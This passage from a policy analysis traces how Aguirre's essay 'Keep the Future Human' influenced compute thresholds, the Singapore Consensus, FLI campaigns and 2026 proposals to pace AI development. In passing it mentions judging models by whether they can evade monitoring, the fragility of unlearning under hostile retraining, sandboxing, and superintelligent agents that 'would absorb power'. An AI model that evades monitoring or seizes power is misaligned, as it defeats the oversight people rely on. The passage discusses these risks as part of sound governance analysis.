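His rules are also generous in leaving out the trial models that researchers train and then discard, which developers use to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a LessWrong post with a score of 3, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the compute used for experiments. With the same researchers, a tenfold cut in that compute would reduce the pace of progress to a little over a third. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors regulations on research compute. He is writing about regulation in general, but his argument suggests that adding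 such regulations to Aguirre's rules would slow the erosion of the cap without banning particular kinds of research.

There are signs that the erosion is speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting text, before later training refines them, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of what the finished models can do hasn't sped up as much. Later training also affects capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

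LessWrong users quickly saw the problem for agreements that rely on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post with a score of 17, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most such proposals, because groups with too little compute to attract monitoring might soon be able to train dangerous models. One user replied that secret projects would therefore be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Aguirre's fallback argument is that even a weakening cap would buy "valuable time". Neither writer mentions him, but they give a reason to expect less time.

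Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, was less alarmed. He pointed out that the disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that Anthropic's next large model, which it had put off training until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would exceed Aguirre's cap. He is an outsider and said he had overestimated earlier Claude models, but if he is right, the cap would still restrict the largest projects, though not most of the models people use.

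Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has held up better than his cap. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation begin at the same figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. The match is not evidence that Anthropic took the number from the essay.

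Kaplan would rather judge finished models by what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Aguirre had allowed for such a change, writing that if compute became largely irrelevant, governments would need a more detailed system based on risk or capability. They would then lose what he likes most about the cap, which is that inspectors can measure compute without agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

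## Where the essay's ideas appear in policy documents and campaigns

Anthropic's threshold is one of several policy proposals that match the essay. The best evidence that someone used the essay is a citation or a credit. If writers use one of Aguirre's distinctive concepts without crediting him, the link is plausible but uncertain. A similar demand alone, such as a limit on compute, is very weak evidence, because people were making those demands before 2025.

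### The Singapore Consensus

Apart from the MIRI paper on halting AI, the most important document known to credit the essay is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025). The report resulted from a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, about seven weeks after Aguirre published the essay, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 11 countries discussed AI safety. It includes a diagram of three overlapping circles for autonomy, generality and intelligence, with AGI in the middle. The caption calls AGI the "triple intersection" and gives the source as "Keep The Future Human".

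Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) kept the diagram and the credit in the second edition, published in July 2026 after another meeting in May. They don't name Aguirre or list him in their references, so anyone counting formal citations would miss the credit.

Several contributors have ties to FLI. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute with Aguirre, helped plan and write the 2025 edition, which lists him under his university, MIT. It lists Ima Bello, James Petrie and Mark Brakel under FLI. In 2026 Tegmark sat on the steering committee, listed under FLI, while Bello helped coordinate the writing and José Villalobos worked in the secretariat. Petrie and Brakel contributed again, and Jaan Tallinn and Sabina Nong also contributed under FLI. Russell, who endorsed the essay, was on the 2025 planning committee and the 2026 steering committee. Aguirre is not on either list of contributors.

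Tegmark, Brakel and Tallinn had all commented on the essay's manuscript. The acknowledgments on Keep the Future Human also credit Richard Mallah with comments, and he contributed to the 2025 edition for another organization. The diagram therefore probably reached the Consensus through someone who already knew Aguirre's work, though neither edition identifies who chose it. The organizers sent drafts to every participant for two rounds of comments, and the diagram stayed in. This suggests the participants found the diagram acceptable, though they may not have found the essay convincing.

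Aguirre uses the triple intersection to identify the systems that governments should prevent. Bengio and colleagues use it to show which systems are hardest to align or control, and then sort safety techniques by the property they limit. They call the Consensus "not a policy document" and leave policy research out of its scope. The 2026 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which Aguirre criticizes for pursuing AGI. These employees could help set research priorities without agreeing to stop that pursuit. The Consensus also offers the triple intersection only as an alternative definition of AGI. The glossary in both editions defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans.

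The techniques moved further from Aguirre's idea between the two editions. In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed research on three kinds of system:

- "minimally-agentic" systems, which developers train to lack autonomy
- systems with a restricted range of knowledge and skills
- systems with a limit on how capable they are within a field

The first of these is close to what Aguirre means by a passive tool. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote mainly about "sandboxing" under the heading of limited autonomy. A sandbox restricts what an agent can affect, for example by keeping it away from a company's live files. A sandboxed agent can still plan and carry out a long task by itself, so it may be highly autonomous by Aguirre's definition.

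They recommend limiting generality through "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in a dangerous subject. A model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons can still write software and give legal advice, so it remains general in Aguirre's sense. Unlearning is also fragile. Bengio and colleagues report that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Aguirre would count a system as passive only if it stayed passive after modest modification, and unlearning would do badly on a similar test for generality.

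The researchers want techniques for avoiding hazardous capabilities to succeed, but they also warn that these are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". They thereby concede a point to critics of Tool AI, who expect customers to prefer less restricted products.

Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues recommend research on hardware that can prove who is running what, where and how much. Such hardware would help with the compute oversight Aguirre proposes, but they cite other work for the idea, including a 2020 paper on verifiable claims about AI. The report therefore takes up his triple intersection, although its hardware recommendation only resembles his proposal.

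### Governments and legislatures

Of the documents known to credit the essay, the Consensus is also the closest to a government document. Singapore organized the meetings, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, served as writing coordinators and in the secretariat. But the participants wrote as individuals, and no government has committed to anything in the text.

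No legislative testimony, response to a government consultation or national government report is known to cite the essay. Carson's endorsement might have helped it reach Congress, but there is no sign that he or anyone else has cited it there. FLI promoted the essay in the same newsletter as its own recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which connects the two as work by the same institute. Even a citation in those recommendations would only have shown FLI using the work of the man who runs it.

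In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Mount, 2026). The report summarizes a June 2025 roundtable on the risks of combining AI with biology, which the federation held in partnership with FLI. The partnership gave FLI a chance to put its views to experts from government and industry. The report needs the same caution, because the partnership isn't evidence that Mount or the participants drew on Aguirre's essay.

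The Future of Life Institute has worked more directly with a government on harm from AI companions, an issue people can address without accepting Aguirre's case against AGI. In March 2026 the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on the issue. They were to produce training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm.

### FLI's later campaigns

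FLI has since put parts of the essay's program into two public appeals and a new policy framework. It released the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* followed in May. *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (Donline, 2026), a blog post by a signatory of the Declaration, reproduces the series announcement.

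| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | A Better Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Ban on the same conditions | Compute rules meant to close the path to it |
| Compute | No provision | No provision | "Compute governance" |
| Liability | No provision | Liability for developers and deployers, with criminal penalties for some executives | Responsibility linked to autonomy |
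| Safety standards | No provision | Independent standards, and review before development of some highly autonomous systems | Assurance in tiers, by capability and risk |

The one-sentence Statement keeps the essay's demand for a ban on superintelligence but leaves out AGI and all four of the essay's measures. A company could therefore build a system that is autonomous, general and as good as human experts without violating the proposed ban. Aguirre wanted governments to stop development before that point. The Statement also makes strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, whereas the essay's caps would last until governments agreed to lift them.

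The Future of Life Institute won much broader support with a narrower demand, a one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and President Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, about a hundred times the essay's downloads from SSRN, though signing one sentence takes far less time than reading the essay. The signatures are evidence of support for a ban, but most of the signers may never have heard of the essay.

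Aguirre continued the argument about loss of control in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. The homepage of *Keep the Future Human*, titled *We must not build AI to replace humans*, advertises the later essay with a subtitle about why superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". This restates his earlier point that owning a very capable system is not the same as controlling it. The subtitle does not mention AGI more broadly or any of the four measures.

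The Declaration came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Aguirre opened the event by arguing that the goal should be human-centered AI rather than AGI, and the G20 Interfaith Forum headed its blog account of the meeting "Keep the Future Human". By then the essay's title was a slogan for FLI's wider work.

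The resulting Declaration contains 33 principles. Its preamble rejects a "race to replace" people and calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", which is very close to the essay's language. The Declaration would require some highly autonomous systems to pass a review before anyone develops them, much as Aguirre's top tier requires approval before training. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm, as they could in the essay for the worst cases of gross negligence. But the Declaration doesn't mention compute or AGI, include strict liability, or credit the essay. The shared language probably does come from Aguirre's work, since he runs FLI, the institute behind the Declaration, and spoke at the meeting, but this means FLI is reusing its own ideas.

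Many of the other principles have little to do with the essay's main argument. They cover children's attachment to chatbots, the labeling of AI-generated content, personal data and legal personhood for AI. This breadth helped FLI recruit people who care about AI for different reasons. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed the Declaration. The signers included Bengio, Bannon, Rice and, more surprisingly, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, a company that Aguirre accuses of joining the race to AGI.

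The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, published a supplemental statement supporting the spirit of the principles. It added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in AI research, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Aguirre wants a large industry of AI tools, which could displace workers, so the unions would still have reason to disagree with him even if governments blocked AGI and superintelligence, as he proposes.

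The Declaration's website also reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. This poll is closer to Aguirre's position than the 2023 survey about slow development that Project Liberty cited. But the poll's organizers were also campaigning for the ban, and the published result doesn't show whether voters would support a ban on AGI or a cap on compute.

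*A Better Path* restored most of the missing policy detail. Its announcement promises liability rules that would make controllable tools more profitable than autonomous agents, tiers of assurance, compute governance and a full account of Tool AI. These are nearly the same topics as in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, where Aguirre set out his compute accounting, an example of closing the gates, the liability regime and the tiers. The announcement presents the proposals as a way to carry out the Declaration and doesn't mention the essay.

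These rules differ from the essay's in two ways. The compute rules aim to close off superintelligence while leaving "beneficial AI development wide open", so the stated target again omits AGI. The liability rules, at least in the announcement, depend only on autonomy, while the essay's depend on all three properties. A rule based on autonomy would be simpler for courts to apply and would directly address the worry that companies will turn tools into agents. It might also cover narrow systems that Aguirre was content to leave alone, such as self-driving cars.

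Aguirre has also widened the problem he describes. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (11 May 2026), in which he discussed the series, lists races for attention, attachment and automation beside the race for superintelligence. The first two concern products people already use, which fits the Declaration's interest in children and chatbots better than the essay's case against AGI.

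### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for some of the same powers. More than 1,100 of them signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter aptly described this as a request for "a slowdown option", since the employees were asking for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

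Aguirre's compute oversight could be one such tool, since governments can't slow a training run they don't know about. He also wants an international agreement. But he has already decided to use these tools to cap compute, and someone who expects to need a slowdown only in an emergency could sign the employees' letter and still reject his caps.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined a more detailed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require the leading laboratories to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Government could block risky training. A laboratory would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

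These proposals most resemble the essay's tiered standards, which also include independent audits and, in the top tier, require official approval before training. A government power to block training could work similarly if companies had to ask permission first. Amodei's plan does not include a compute cap or strict liability among its main elements.

Neither Amodei nor the employees are known to have cited Aguirre. Both had a more immediate reason to act, because AI was already doing a growing share of the laboratories' research.

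Amodei's waiting period has no equivalent in the essay. Aguirre's caps would hold AI below a fixed level until governments agreed to raise it, whereas Amodei would let a company move to the next level once the wait was over. Even with a 90-day wait, a company could in principle take about four such steps a year. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks but still intends to train it.
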